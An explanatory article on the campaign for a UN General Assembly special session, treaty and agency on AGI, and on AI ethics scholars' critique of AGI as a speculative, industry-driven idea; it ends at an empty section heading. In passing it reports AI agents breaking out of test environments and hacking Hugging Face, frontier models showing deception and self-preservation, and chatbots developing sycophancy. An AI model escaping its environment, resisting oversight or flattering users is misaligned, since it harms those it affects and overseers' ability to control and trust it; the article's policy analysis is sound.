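# AI ethics scholars' critique of AGI as a subject for United Nations governance

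## The proposals for UN action on AGI and the case for them

Since 2024, a group of futurists, AI researchers and former presidents of the United Nations General Assembly has asked the Assembly to hold a special session on artificial general intelligence (AGI). The term is contested, but it roughly means AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of cognitive tasks. The group also wants governments to consider a treaty on AGI and an agency for it. Some AI ethics scholars, including Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Alex Hanna and Abeba Birhane, think AGI is a speculative idea that industry promotes and that draws attention away from harms AI already causes. At the UN, the disagreement is over whether the General Assembly should take up AGI separately or deal with AI as a whole.

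### AGI and superintelligence

Most of the proposals come from a May 2025 report by an expert panel that advised the Council of Presidents, a body of former presidents of the General Assembly. The report's Dutch edition, UNCPGA's *Governance van de overgang naar kunstmatige algemene intelligentie (AGI)* (2025), defines AGI as AI systems that equal or surpass human performance on most cognitive tasks. According to the annex, no definition of AGI is universally accepted, but most experts would expect a general-purpose AI that can learn, edit its own code and act autonomously on new problems.

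These descriptions cover different systems. An AI could do most office work as well as people do without ever changing its own code. By May 2026 Jerome Glenn, the futurist who chaired the panel, was addressing this by dividing AGI into three stages. In *Artificial General Intelligence*, a set of slides for the Council, Glenn (2026) called systems that match people on diverse cognitive tasks "early AGI" and added that by this definition "some say we have achieved AGI". "Mid AGI", which could rewrite its own code and keep improving itself, might be two to five years away. "Later AGI" would pass into superintelligence, the usual term for AI that far exceeds people in most domains. A delegate who hears that AGI may arrive within the decade therefore needs to ask which stage is meant, because the first may already be here and the worst fears are about the other two.

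"Superintelligence" now has a second meaning. On 22 September 2026, Donald Trump told the General Assembly that the United States would now use that name for artificial intelligence in general. In *Is it 'killer robots' or 'super intelligence'?*, Borenstein (2026) noted that the leaders who spoke after Trump kept using the old term.

### From an open letter to an expert report

The campaign began with the Millennium Project, a nonprofit futures research organisation that Glenn heads. On 9 September 2024 it and two academic bodies wrote to Philémon Yang, the incoming president of the General Assembly. The 230 political, business and academic leaders who signed the Millennium Project's *Open letter to the President of UNGA* (2024) warned that many versions of unregulated AGI could reach the internet within the decade, and asked for a special session on AGI. The session would give a "committee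 of the willing" the job of drafting a UN convention on AI, with one part on the narrow systems in use today and another on AGI. An agency for AI "in all its forms" might follow. The later report left out the proposal for narrow systems.

That report grew out of a meeting of the Council of Presidents in Seoul in 2024, which called for a panel of AGI experts. *Governance of the transition to AGI* (dw2, 2025), a blog by David Wood, reproduces the terms of reference, under which the panel was to focus on AGI that nobody had yet achieved "rather than current forms of more narrow AI systems" and to stress the urgency of the matter. The annex to the report adds that the panel should respond to private-sector AGI leaders who had called for international coordination, and describes a special session as probably the quickest and cheapest way to start a global conversation. When the panel recommended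 urgent action and a special session, it was therefore repeating what its commissioners had already proposed. The recommendations may still be right, but nobody had asked the panel to weigh a session on AGI against one on AI as a whole, so its report is weak evidence for choosing between them.

The nine members included Glenn; Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner and one of the most cited computer scientists alive; Stuart Russell of Berkeley, co-author of the standard AI textbook; Lan Xue, who chairs China's national expert committee on AI governance; and Jaan Tallinn, a founder of Skype who invests in AGI safety. The other four came from Brazil, South Korea, Bulgaria and Costa Rica. The group gave the Council an interim report in Bratislava in April 2025 and published the final report on 28 May.

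Some newspapers then attributed the report to the wrong body. NDTV's *UN Sounds Alarm On AI Nearing Human-Like Intelligence 'AGI', Urges Action* told readers that "the United Nations has warned" about human-level AI, but the UN had issued no such warning. The Council's Bratislava Declaration, which Slovakia circulated at the UN under cover of Galbavy (2025), *Letter dated 22 April 2025 from the Chargé d'affaires a.i*, sets out how the report was commissioned and passed on. The Council's chairman, the former Assembly president Han Seung-soo, appointed the panel of nine experts. The Council, which is made up of former office-holders, welcomed the interim report in a single paragraph and asked the chairman to send the final version to the president of the Assembly. In the next paragraph it expressed the hope that the Assembly would grant it observer status, which it did not yet have. The declaration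 gives far more space to Gaza, Ukraine and the choice of the next Secretary-General. The Council can advise the UN but not bind it, and no member state voted on the report.

### What each recommendation would do

A special session is a meeting of the General Assembly on a single subject, held outside its regular yearly session. Under Article 20 of the UN Charter, the Secretary-General convenes one when the Security Council or a majority of member states asks for it. The campaigners have addressed their letters to the president of the Assembly, who therefore cannot call one alone. The proposed session would discuss AGI's benefits and risks and take up four further proposals.

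One proposal is a global observatory that would track research and development relevant to AGI and give member states early warning of security problems. It would draw on the UN's scientific panel on AI and on a method that UNESCO uses to assess how ready countries are for AI. This is the most modest of the proposals and the easiest to picture, since it needs no new law.

The panel also wanted an international system of best practices and certification for "secure and trustworthy AGI". The report's section on this proposal contains only a sentence repeated from an earlier page, about AGI perhaps arriving this decade and the need for robust governance, and doesn't explain who would certify what. In his November 2025 slides, *AGI Governance and the United Nations*, Glenn described the purpose as certifying the security, development and use of AGI, and verifying that a system is aligned with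 human values, under control and not deceptive. The panel itself wrote that leading developers have no viable proposal for preventing AGI's gravest risks with high confidence, so an outside certifier would have to confirm what the developers cannot yet establish themselves.

A framework convention, such as the UN's climate convention, is a treaty that sets general aims and leaves detailed duties to later protocols. The proposed convention on AGI would sort systems into tiers of risk and match each tier with a response, from common standards and licences up to joint research facilities for the most dangerous work. It would also set "red lines or tripwires", points in development that call for a halt or an intervention. The panel left negotiators to decide where the tiers and lines should fall.

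The panel's last proposal, which press accounts can easily overstate, formally recommended a study, preferably a fast one, of whether a UN agency for AGI is feasible. The panel mentioned the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities, as a model that people have suggested, but cautioned that AGI would be far harder to govern than nuclear energy. Yet the report's summary lists the agency itself among the topics for the session to discuss, and its conclusion includes a dedicated agency in the overall approach. In his slides of November 2025, Glenn is more open about this aim and urges people to write to their governments for a session "leading to an International AGI Agency".

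### The proponents' case

The panel argued that AGI needs separate treatment because it would pose a different kind of danger from present AI. In its view, today's risks come mainly from people who misuse the technology, whereas AGI might form and carry out catastrophic plans itself, faster than people could notice and respond. If that is right, rules about who may use AI, and for what, would not address the central problem, because AGI could cause a catastrophe without anyone misusing it. The panel added that the UN's existing texts on AI had directed the world's attention to current systems, which left a gap on AGI.

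The argument about time follows from this, and it is stronger than it may first appear because it does not require a firm date. All nine members thought AGI could well arrive within the decade. They cited the hundreds of billions of dollars that companies were spending on it and the growing use of the strongest models in AI research itself, and they also relied on company leaders' forecasts. But national and international governance takes years to build, so if there is even a fair chance of AGI by 2030, a government that waits for certainty will start too late. Paul Shrivastava, co-president of the Club of Rome, a think tank on long-term global problems, has drawn the same lesson from other global risks. The Club of Rome's *Global thought leaders call for emergency UN General Assembly session* (2026) argues that by the time a threat is undeniable, the window for effective action has already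 narrowed.

The case for early action rests mainly on irreversibility. The panel pointed to deception and self-preservation in frontier models of the time. It feared that more autonomous, self-improving systems, once built into infrastructure, could become uncontrollable, and that "there may be no way to return to a state of reliable human oversight". Waiting to learn more is sensible when people can correct a mistake, but it may be catastrophic when they cannot, so even a modest probability can justify acting early. This reasoning is weak on its own because it would justify a special session on any sufficiently terrible possibility. Proponents also need the probability to be more than token, so their case depends heavily on forecasts and on how models behave in tests.

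Competition is another part of the case for UN action, because a company or state that slows down for safety's sake may lose to one that does not. And a system that escapes control in one country would not stop at its border. The panel concluded that these risks call for coordination among all nations, and that only the UN seemed well placed to provide it. The need for such coordination is hard to dispute, but the UN's role is more open to question, because very few states are home to the companies developing the most advanced AI, and an agreement among those few might achieve more than a resolution of all 193 UN members.

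One of the six outcomes the panel wanted to prevent was the loss of AGI's benefits, such as cures for cancer, tutoring fitted to each pupil, an end to poverty, and help with climate change. It argued that without common rules, the world might waste or misdirect these benefits. The convention is meant to share them fairly as well as to contain the dangers. Most members of the Assembly will never build a frontier model, so they may find the promise of shared benefits more attractive than the protection from danger.

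The panel's other fears are weaker reasons to treat AGI as a separate subject. It listed weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks on power grids and hospitals, and a concentration of wealth and power that could bring mass unemployment, loss of privacy and machine-made propaganda. All of these could arise without AGI, since AI well short of it can help an attacker or entrench a monopoly. Critics of AGI talk also complain of concentrated power. These fears are good reasons to govern AI, whether or not it is AGI.

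### The appeals of 2026

Progress at the UN was slow. Glenn (2025), in *Mini Trip Report*, described a dinner in New York that September where the Council discussed UN priorities, including AGI, with the new Assembly president, Annalena Baerbock. He wrote that arrangements to brief member states were under way. Six months later, the Club of Rome's *Open letter to the President of the UN General Assembly*, published on 16 March 2026, was still asking Baerbock's office to brief member states on the report. It also asked her office to distribute the report to them and work towards a special session. More than thirty people signed, including Glenn. Most belonged to the Club of Rome or worked on sustainability and futures studies, so the letter is stronger as evidence that the worry had spread beyond computer science than as technical authority. The signatories put Big Tech's expected investment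 in AGI at $650 billion. They congratulated the UN on its new scientific panel, objected that the panel's terms of reference did not reflect the urgency of AGI, and asked it to devote a working group to the subject.

The proponents did not get an AGI group on the UN's scientific panel. Glenn's slides of May 2026 quote Bengio, by then the panel's co-chair, as regretting this. One group did cover misalignment, the problem of AI that pursues aims its makers did not intend. But Bengio reported that the members were "much more worried about current harms", along with inequality, human rights and the environment, and resisted what seemed hypothetical. The resistance came from members with industry ties "but also from ordinary academics". The dispute between the proponents and the critics was therefore also going on inside the panel. The quotation is second-hand, from a campaigner's slides, but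 it is easier to believe because it runs against the campaigner's interest.

### What the UN has done

The UN's institutions have so far treated AI as one subject. In September 2024, the month of the first open letter, the Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on AI published its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024). Tallinn was also a member of that body. The body called global governance of AI "imperative", according to ABC News' *UN experts urge United Nations to lay foundations for global governance*. It was more reserved about a new agency. The report includes "An international AI agency?", with the question mark, among its reflections on institutional models, separate from its proposals.

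In August 2025 the Assembly adopted, by consensus, a resolution that created two bodies. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts who assess the technology's risks, opportunities and impact. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a forum where governments and others discuss policy. The UN's official account, *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*, describes the resolution's aims as sustainable development and closing digital divides, and does not mention AGI. Iraq spoke for the Group of 77 and China, the main bloc of developing countries and a majority of the UN's members, and stressed equitable access to AI and a full role for those countries in shaping its rules.

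Neither body can regulate. UN News (2026) describes the Scientific Panel's role as scientific rather than regulatory, and the Dialogue is for discussion. The Dialogue met in Geneva in July 2026 and is due to meet in New York in 2027. Even so, when the Assembly appointed the Panel's members early in 2026, the United States asked for a recorded vote and, as Newsday reported, objected strongly. The Assembly approved the 40 members overwhelmingly.

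At the General Assembly's General Debate in September 2026, the yearly round of speeches by national leaders, 128 of 194 statements mentioned AI, up from five in 2022, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). More delegations raised AI than climate change or human rights, as 尚 (2026) reported for the Chinese news agency Xinhua in *第81届联合国大会一般性辩论闭幕*. The count covers all statements about AI, so it does not show how many speakers wanted AGI singled out. Days before the debate, Secretary-General António Guterres had named runaway AI as one of three existential threats. In the debate he proposed a multilateral framework for managing AI risks with independent oversight, according to Xinhua's *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026).

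On 23 September the Security Council, with France presiding, held its first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, including loss of human control. That week the Scientific Panel had described how AI agents built by OpenAI broke out of their test environments in July and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Executives of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face addressed the Council, as did Bengio, who said that no country could contain the risks alone and asked for a common definition of AI incidents and a shared way to report them. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) also reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed narrow agreements that every state could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons.

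The subject that day was "frontier AI", meaning the most advanced models available now. This is a third way to define which systems are under discussion, and it somewhat weakens the argument for a session on AGI, because the Council could discuss loss of control, the proponents' central worry, without first agreeing on what AGI is or when it will come. Proponents can fairly answer that a briefing falls far short of a treaty.

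The two leading AI powers took opposite positions. In his speech to the Assembly, Trump ruled out American support for any "globalist scheme" to control the technology. At the Council, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, warned against letting international dialogue "drift toward global governance". China called for shared global governance, according to The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026), and The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) describes Beijing as not opposed to international oversight within the UN framework. Washington objects to any global control of AI, so its objection would apply to both an AGI agency and a general AI agency. The two countries still reached a narrow deal on AI incidents, which the Center on International Cooperation lists among that week's developments.

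As of December 2026, the UN has held no special session on AGI and has none scheduled. A request signed by a majority of members, or 97 governments, would be enough to call one. The United States could not block such a request by itself, but someone would have to collect the signatures. In May, Glenn listed a request by member states as an item for the Council of Presidents to discuss, and named no government that had offered to lead it.

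## Why the critics call AGI speculative and driven by industry

Most of the critics came to the AGI debate from work on systems already in use. Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist, co-led Google's ethical AI team until 2020. Democracy Now!'s *Deep Unlearning* (2026) recounts that Google fired her over a paper on large language models, the systems behind chatbots, though Google called her departure a resignation. The paper, widely known as "Stochastic Parrots", warned of the models' financial cost, environmental harm and tendency to promote racism. Emily Bender, a professor of linguistics at the University of Washington, co-wrote it. Gebru then founded the Distributed AI Research Institute, where the sociologist Alex Hanna directs research. Abeba Birhane, a cognitive scientist, has studied the values that machine-learning researchers build into their work. These scholars mostly argue against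 AGI as an idea and against the companies that say they are building it. Few have addressed the proposed special session by name.

### A term without an agreed test

In *The Myth of AGI*, Hanna and Bender (2025) argue that the term "AGI" refers to no particular technology, and that people define it to suit their finances or their beliefs. They cite OpenAI's charter, which defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", and a leaked agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft, which set the bar at a system that could generate $100 billion in profit. They also cite Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, who admits to having no short definition. If they are right, a company can announce that AGI is near or has arrived, and nobody can show that the company is wrong.

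Hanna and Bender also think that officials' belief in the promise of AGI helped to motivate Stargate, the data-centre project that Trump announced in January 2025, and a ten-year ban on state AI laws that the House of Representatives passed that year and the Senate later removed. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, has also used that promise to excuse present harm, saying that people shouldn't worry about AI's carbon emissions because AGI will solve climate change.

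Part of the critics' case is out of date. Hanna and Bender complained that belief in AGI leads people to think a program good at "predicting words from other words" can do science, but by September 2026 AI companies were publishing results on large open problems in mathematics. The computer scientist Ringer (2026) complained in *AI Company Leaders Capitalize on Fear to Lobby for Regulations* that the companies rushed these results out in a way that disempowered mathematicians. The critics' point about definitions still holds, because building a very capable system doesn't settle what AGI means.

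*Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues, 2025) makes a more careful version of the argument. Its sixteen authors, who include Ringer and researchers at Google and Hugging Face, were addressing fellow researchers, not governments. They describe six "traps" that talk of AGI makes worse, two of which are mainly about research practice. In "supercharging bad science", vague goals produce experiments that nobody can refute. In the "goal lottery", money or luck can decide which goals a field adopts.

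The remaining four would matter to anyone drafting a treaty. An "illusion of consensus" arises when people believe they agree because they use the same word, even though they mean different things by it. Delegates could all vote for a convention on AGI while some had in mind a program that does office work and others a machine that rewrites its own code. "Presuming value-neutrality" means treating a political choice as a technical one. For example, a definition based on economic value gives little weight to unpaid work. "Generality debt" builds up when developers avoid deciding what a system is for by saying that it will do everything. "Normalized exclusion" means leaving most communities and disciplines out of setting goals for a technology that its makers expect to change everyone's life. The Group of 77 made a similar complaint about AI in general when it asked the General Assembly for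 a full role in shaping the rules.

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues acknowledge the best objection to their critique, which is that bad definitions of AGI can be replaced with better ones. They say that a 2023 proposal by Morris and others, which borrows from the levels used to grade self-driving cars, arguably avoids some of the traps. Glenn's three stages of AGI are a similar attempt. The critics answer that the words "general" and "intelligence" imply so much that people will project hopes and fears onto any definition. That is a good reason for researchers to choose other goals, but a weaker reason for governments to avoid the subject, because a treaty can cover systems based on what they can do, such as copying themselves to other computers, without using the term AGI. The critics also accept that strong consensus on one goal may be crucial in some cases, such as collective action on the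 climate, and the campaigners for a special session would say that AGI is another such case.

Luccioni and LaCroix (2026), in *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F*ck AI'?*, extend the argument from AGI to "AI" itself, and apply it to protesters as well as companies. "AI" can mean a method, a model, a product, a network of data centres or an imaginary future machine. No criteria settle what counts as AI, and the things given that name may have no technical essence in common. People who condemn "AI" as one thing therefore strengthen the impression that companies want to sell, of a single, powerful agent. The confusion also helps executives defend new data centres by saying that AI will help to fix the climate. The programs most useful for climate modelling and materials science are mainly small predictive ones, while large language models drive the building boom.

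Luccioni and LaCroix conclude that policy meant to govern "AI" will "systematically (and necessarily) fail". That claim is too strong, and some of their own evidence counts against it. They report that OpenAI and Anthropic adopted watermarks in response to the European Union's AI Act, which has required providers to mark AI-generated content since August 2026. Legislators already regulate mixed categories, such as drugs and vehicles, by writing different rules for different kinds. Luccioni and LaCroix also admire the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on the ozone layer, because expert panels kept proposing amendments as the science developed. Their argument also creates a problem for anyone who wants the UN to deal with AI as a whole, because "AI" may be too vague to govern if AGI is.

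### The TESCREAL argument

In their 2024 paper *The TESCREAL Bundle*, Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres trace the wish to build AGI to seven overlapping movements whose initials make up the acronym: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Transhumanists want to use technology to overcome the limits of the human body, and the extropians were an especially optimistic group of them. Singularitarians expect self-improving machines to transform the world abruptly. Modern cosmists hope that people will merge with machines and spread through space. The rationalists are a largely online community that tries to reason better and has long worried about AI. Effective altruists use evidence and calculation to do as much good as they can, and longtermists hold that effects on the far future should weigh most in present decisions.

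Transhumanism is the link to eugenics, the movement to "improve" humanity by controlling who has children. Julian Huxley, the biologist who popularised the word "transhumanism", was also president of the British Eugenics Society. Gebru and Torres see the eugenicists' ambition in the hope of creating beings superior to humans. They discussed the acronym at *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, a public Truthdig event whose transcript the magazine published in a series on eugenics.

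An idea's origins can't show that it is false. Francis Galton and Karl Pearson were eugenicists who developed much of modern statistics, and their methods still work. Similarly, whether an AI system can escape human control doesn't depend on the beliefs of the people who influenced its makers. Origins matter more for questions of value, such as which abilities count as intelligence and whose idea of a good future a company is pursuing, and knowing the history gives readers a reason to examine the answers more closely.

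The TESCREAL bundle fits some people much better than others. In an interview, *The real danger of AI (w/ Timnit Gebru)* (Duran, 2026), Gebru named Jaan Tallinn among the billionaires who have funded AI while calling it an existential risk, and Tallinn sat on the expert panel that proposed the UN session. But the 2026 open letter came mainly from the circle of the Club of Rome, which is best known for warning about limits to growth. People at the centre of the bundle also want opposite things. Hanna and Bender contrast Ray Kurzweil, a futurist who looks forward to superintelligence, with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who fears that it will kill everyone. The TESCREAL label does not help a delegate predict what either man would want from the UN.

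The same paper contains a better argument that doesn't depend on history. Engineers test a product under standard operating conditions. According to Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, Gebru and Torres object that this is hard when a developer advertises "a universal algorithm for learning and acting in any environment". Developers can reply that they test general systems on large samples of tasks, but a sample may miss a situation that matters. The critics are close to the UN campaigners on this point, since the campaigners' panel also doubted that developers could vouch for the safety of such systems.

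### Who gains from promises and warnings

Gebru hears the same message in promises of utopia and warnings of extinction. She told Duran that the founders are promising the public utopia if they control AI and an apocalypse if they don't. Both claims present the product as immensely powerful and its makers as the people to trust. She connected the latest warnings with the stock market listings that OpenAI and Anthropic were planning and the defence contracts they want. That May, Bender had complained of "unsubstantiated claims of power" in a BBC article, which Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026) summarises.

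Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, compares AI companies with cigarette makers. In December 1953, tobacco executives met in New York and decided to answer the evidence against smoking by calling for more research. Kayser-Bril argues that AI executives answer evidence of present harm by pointing to a greater future danger, a trick that even the nuclear industry never tried. In March 2023, while the EU was negotiating its AI Act, some AI executives called for a moratorium on new language models, but none of them observed it. By September, the president of the European Commission was repeating the language of existential risk and praising the industry's voluntary rules. The timing is consistent with this account but doesn't prove it, because the moratorium letter also came days after the release of GPT-4, which worried many people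 with no stake in the AI Act.

Gebru also makes a more specific charge of regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes the rules that should restrain it. She told Goodman (2026), in *The Real Existential Risk Is AI Company CEOs*, that technology leaders were lobbying for "self-policing and self-regulation" to avoid liability under existing law. Two days earlier, several of them had signed voluntary safety standards with Trump at the White House. Amba Kak, a former adviser to the US Federal Trade Commission, thinks public fear has made it impossible for the companies to oppose every rule. In AI Now Institute's *AI giants go on charm offensive to avert public backlash*, she says their next best move is "to place yourself in the driver's seat". David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises Trump on AI, makes the same charge against Anthropic, according to a PBS broadcast carried by TPT. People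 with such different politics can agree on the charge, so it gives a government little guidance on which rules to adopt.

Alexander (2026), a psychiatrist and blogger from the rationalist community, gives the fullest reply in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*. He cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers who had presented at major AI conferences, most of them academics without company ties. Over half put the chance of human extinction, or of a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, at 10% or more. Dario Amodei was debating the dangers of superintelligence in 2013, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award for deep learning. Hinton and Bengio now campaign about the risk, while LeCun, who runs an AI company, says he isn't worried.

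This is strong evidence that executives did not invent the danger to sell products. It is much weaker evidence against Kayser-Bril's version, which requires no secret plan, since executives may believe a story and still repeat it because it helps them. Gebru doesn't think the fear is new either. She recalls Elon Musk telling her in 2015 that AI, unlike climate change, could kill every human being. But she told Duran that the coming listings gave companies a motive to play up the danger, and then that companies were using the danger as an excuse not to list. A motive that explains both outcomes is hard to test. Even if it were proven, it would only be a reason to discount what executives say and to look for evidence from people with nothing to sell.

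### "Rogue" models and legal responsibility

The critics also argue that describing AI models as autonomous helps companies avoid liability for harm. In a WIRED interview quoted by Moskovitz (2026), Gebru responded to talk of models going rogue by asking, "Can a bridge decide to collapse?" After a collapse, she said, people ask who built the bridge so badly, not whether it was ethical or sentient. Ringer likewise accuses companies of laundering responsibility to their tools. A company chooses what to build and how to test it, but if the public accepts that the model "decided" to do harm, the blame falls on something no court can punish, and the company has less reason to be careful next time. Luccioni and LaCroix think this happened after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, when talk of autonomy made OpenAI's security failures look like unpredictable quirks of behaviour. In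 their view, ordinary law on cybersecurity, product safety and corporate responsibility was enough to examine what went wrong.

Some courts already agree with Luccioni and LaCroix. In one case they cite, from 2024, Air Canada had to compensate a customer whom its chatbot had misled. The tribunal rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. A German court has since held chatbot operators liable for false statements their systems generate. Luccioni and LaCroix admit that such rulings remain isolated.

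But someone can believe that a model acted on its own and still hold its maker liable. In many legal systems, a person who keeps a tiger must pay for the harm it does, however careful they were, because tigers are dangerous and hard to control. Lawmakers could treat an unpredictable model the same way. The comparison with a bridge also overlooks that engineers can calculate the load a bridge will bear, whereas developers often can't predict what an agent will do. Investigators therefore need to study the model's behaviour as well as the company's decisions.

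A more serious problem for the liability argument is that courts award damages only after the harm, and only against a defendant within their reach. That is little help if the harm is an irreversible catastrophe. Gebru's own comparison suggests a remedy, because she added that bridge builders need permits, which are a form of approval in advance. The licences in the panel's proposed convention would work in much the same way. Luccioni and LaCroix are warier of this approach, since strict licensing can protect large companies from small competitors.

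### Expected value and the far future

AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit that investigates automated decision-making, objects to the reasoning that puts AGI ahead of everything else. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Müller and Spielkamp make three criticisms of this reasoning, aimed mainly at effective altruism and longtermism.

The critics object to what they call technological determinism. People assume that AGI is coming and design policy around it, although whether to build it is itself a policy question. Citizens then discuss how to align a superintelligence and never get to ask what kinds of AI they want. This criticism fairly applies to Sam Altman's statement that OpenAI was "now confident we know how to build AGI". It doesn't apply to Yudkowsky, whom Müller and Spielkamp cite as a pessimistic determinist, because the article they cite calls for shutting AI development down,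 which would make no sense if he thought it unstoppable. The UN panel's red lines also make sense only if governments can halt AI development.

The charge of false precision concerns expected value, which is the size of an outcome multiplied by its probability. Müller and Spielkamp complain that, under this method, even a 1% chance of affecting virtually infinite future generations outweighs anything that affects only the present. Suppose a government can either save a million people for certain or pay for work that cuts the chance of human extinction by one percentage point. About eight billion people are alive, so the second option saves an expected 80 million lives. If the government also counts 100 trillion possible future people, the figure rises to about a trillion.

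| Cut in the chance of extinction | Expected lives saved, counting only people alive now | Expected lives saved, counting 100 trillion future people as well |
|---|---|---|
| 1 percentage point | 80 million | about 1 trillion |
| 1 in 10,000 | 800,000 | about 10 billion |
| 1 in a million | 8,000 | about 100 million |

If the government counts only people alive today, saving a million people for certain is better than either of the two smaller cuts in risk. If it also counts future people, both cuts in risk are better than saving the million, even when the probability is a one-in-a-million guess. These probabilities are a kind of guess because there are no past cases of extinction by AI to count, so researchers ask experts for their opinions. Multiplying an opinion by 100 trillion gives an answer that looks far more exact than it is.

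But the top row shows why concern about AI catastrophe doesn't need longtermism. If the risk is large and people can reduce it, the lives of those now alive are reason enough to act. Many of the warnings are about people alive today. Wright (2026), in *‘Runaway Industrialization’ Could Make Earth Inhospitable, OpenAI Researcher Warns*, reported that Bilal Chughtai, who had just left Google DeepMind, wrote that AI could "kill us all" and that time to prevent it might be running out. The UN panel, too, was worried about systems that might arrive this decade. People still disagree about how large the risk is and how far any given measure would reduce it. Müller and Spielkamp's doubts about subjective probabilities apply to both numbers, and nobody knows whether a convention on AGI would belong in the top row or the bottom one. But a government can't avoid the problem by declining to estimate,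 because spending nothing on a danger amounts to judging it negligible.

They also argue that this reasoning is not politically neutral, though it seems so because nearly everyone opposes extinction. It gives dignity and justice less weight only because they are hard to quantify. On a rights-based view, a government may not violate one person's basic rights to produce a larger benefit elsewhere. Müller and Spielkamp also suspect that forecasters neglect slower routes to disaster, such as human rights abuses that erode democracy until countries can no longer cooperate against any threat, though they say this needs empirical research. These objections are a good argument against letting one risk override every other concern, but they give little reason to ignore catastrophe, since people also have a right to life.

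Müller and Spielkamp write that AlgorithmWatch takes long-term risks seriously and rejects AGI only "as the sole focus". They want democratic participation, rights and evidence to set the priorities. Gebru, by contrast, told Duran that "magical machine gods don't exist". Even Kayser-Bril, AlgorithmWatch's head of journalism, wrote that the executives' warnings rely more on *The Terminator* and *The Matrix* than on facts. Someone who shares Gebru's view has reason to think that a UN session on AGI would have no real subject. Müller and Spielkamp's position allows the UN to discuss loss of control, as long as present harms stay on the agenda.

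## What the critique means for a UN session or agency on AGI

A few critics have addressed the UN directly, but apparently none has mentioned the proposed special session. Birhane sat on the Secretary-General's advisory body on AI and gave a keynote at the UN's AI for Good summit in Geneva in July 2025. That September, Amba Kak, co-director of the AI Now Institute, spoke at a General Assembly meeting on AI governance. Others have criticised UN texts or answered a general question about global governance. What they would want delegates to do about an AGI session or agency therefore has to be inferred from their wider views.

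Some critics want the UN to do more about AI. In *AI Now Co-ED Amba Kak Gives Remarks Before the UN General Assembly*, Kak (2025) didn't mention AGI, but she backed the new Scientific Panel because governments can't rely on companies "grading their own homework". She also asked for a globally coordinated effort to stop the firms that control AI's resources from shutting out competitors, and for money to support independent experts.

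### The Scientific Panel's definition of AI

On 1 July 2026 the United Nations released the Scientific Panel's first report, the *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), as groundwork for a comprehensive one due in 2027. The preliminary report defines AI systems as machine systems that "perceive, learn and act". In *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI* (2026), Salvaggio, who researches AI and the humanities at Cambridge, objects that this wording leaves out the people who build the systems. Salvaggio compares it with the definition in the EU's AI Act and two from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich democracies.

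| Definition | Where a system's objectives come from | How it describes autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| OECD, 2019 | People: "human-defined objectives" | "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy" |
| OECD, 2023 | No mention of people: "explicit or implicit objectives" | Systems "vary in their levels of autonomy" |
| EU AI Act, 2024 | No mention of people: "explicit or implicit objectives" | "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy" |
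| UN Scientific Panel, 2026 | No mention of objectives | Systems work "with varying degrees of autonomy" |

In 2023 the OECD removed the word "designed" and the statement that people define a system's objectives. The EU put "designed" back. The Panel removed it again, along with any mention of objectives. The Panel's text mentions people a few lines later, but only as the source of the writing, images and code that models learn from.

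A definition that presents AI as something that perceives and acts by itself describes what Salvaggio calls "the system from nowhere". Harm then seems to come from the machine alone, and readers may stop asking who chose the training data, what the training rewarded and who released the product, although regulators could intervene at each of those points. Governments with no AI researchers of their own may adopt the Panel's framing in their policies, which would spread the omission.

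But a definition doesn't have to name everyone who has a duty. One clause of the AI Act defines an AI system, and others put duties on the companies that supply and use it. Salvaggio's objection is stronger against the rest of the Panel's report, because the Panel can't impose duties and offers governments only descriptions. He quotes its statement that chatbots "have developed sycophancy", a habit of flattering users and agreeing with them. He answers that companies strengthened that habit when they trained models on people's judgments of the models' answers, and that executives then released the models.

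Salvaggio goes too far, though, when he treats such behaviour as engineered. People tend to prefer agreeable answers and training rewards what people prefer, so a model can become flattering without anyone planning it. Salvaggio himself calls the flattery a byproduct. Its makers are still responsible for it, since they chose the training method and decided to release the product. The United Nations report warns that there is no scientific guarantee that AI agents will follow instructions. A company that knows this and still releases an agent is answerable for that decision, so the warning adds to its responsibility.

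Salvaggio also sees the influence of Bengio, the Panel's co-chair, in the definition, and regards warnings of extinction as free advertising for the industry. That view of Bengio's influence is hard to reconcile with Bengio's complaint, as Glenn quoted it, that the Panel's members resisted hypothetical risks. For the next report, Salvaggio suggests following the UN's climate panel, which repeats every year that human activity is warming the planet. The AI panel could start from a line it has already written: "The primary drivers of harm are design and deployment decisions".

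A convention on AGI would be open to the same objection, though Salvaggio doesn't discuss one. The experts who proposed it feared that AGI might form and carry out catastrophic plans on its own. Delegates who start from that fear may discuss the machine's goals before they ask who is building it. Since a treaty can't bind a machine, the drafters would have to impose the licences and red lines on developers anyway, and doing so could avoid this problem.

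### Birhane and "AI for good"

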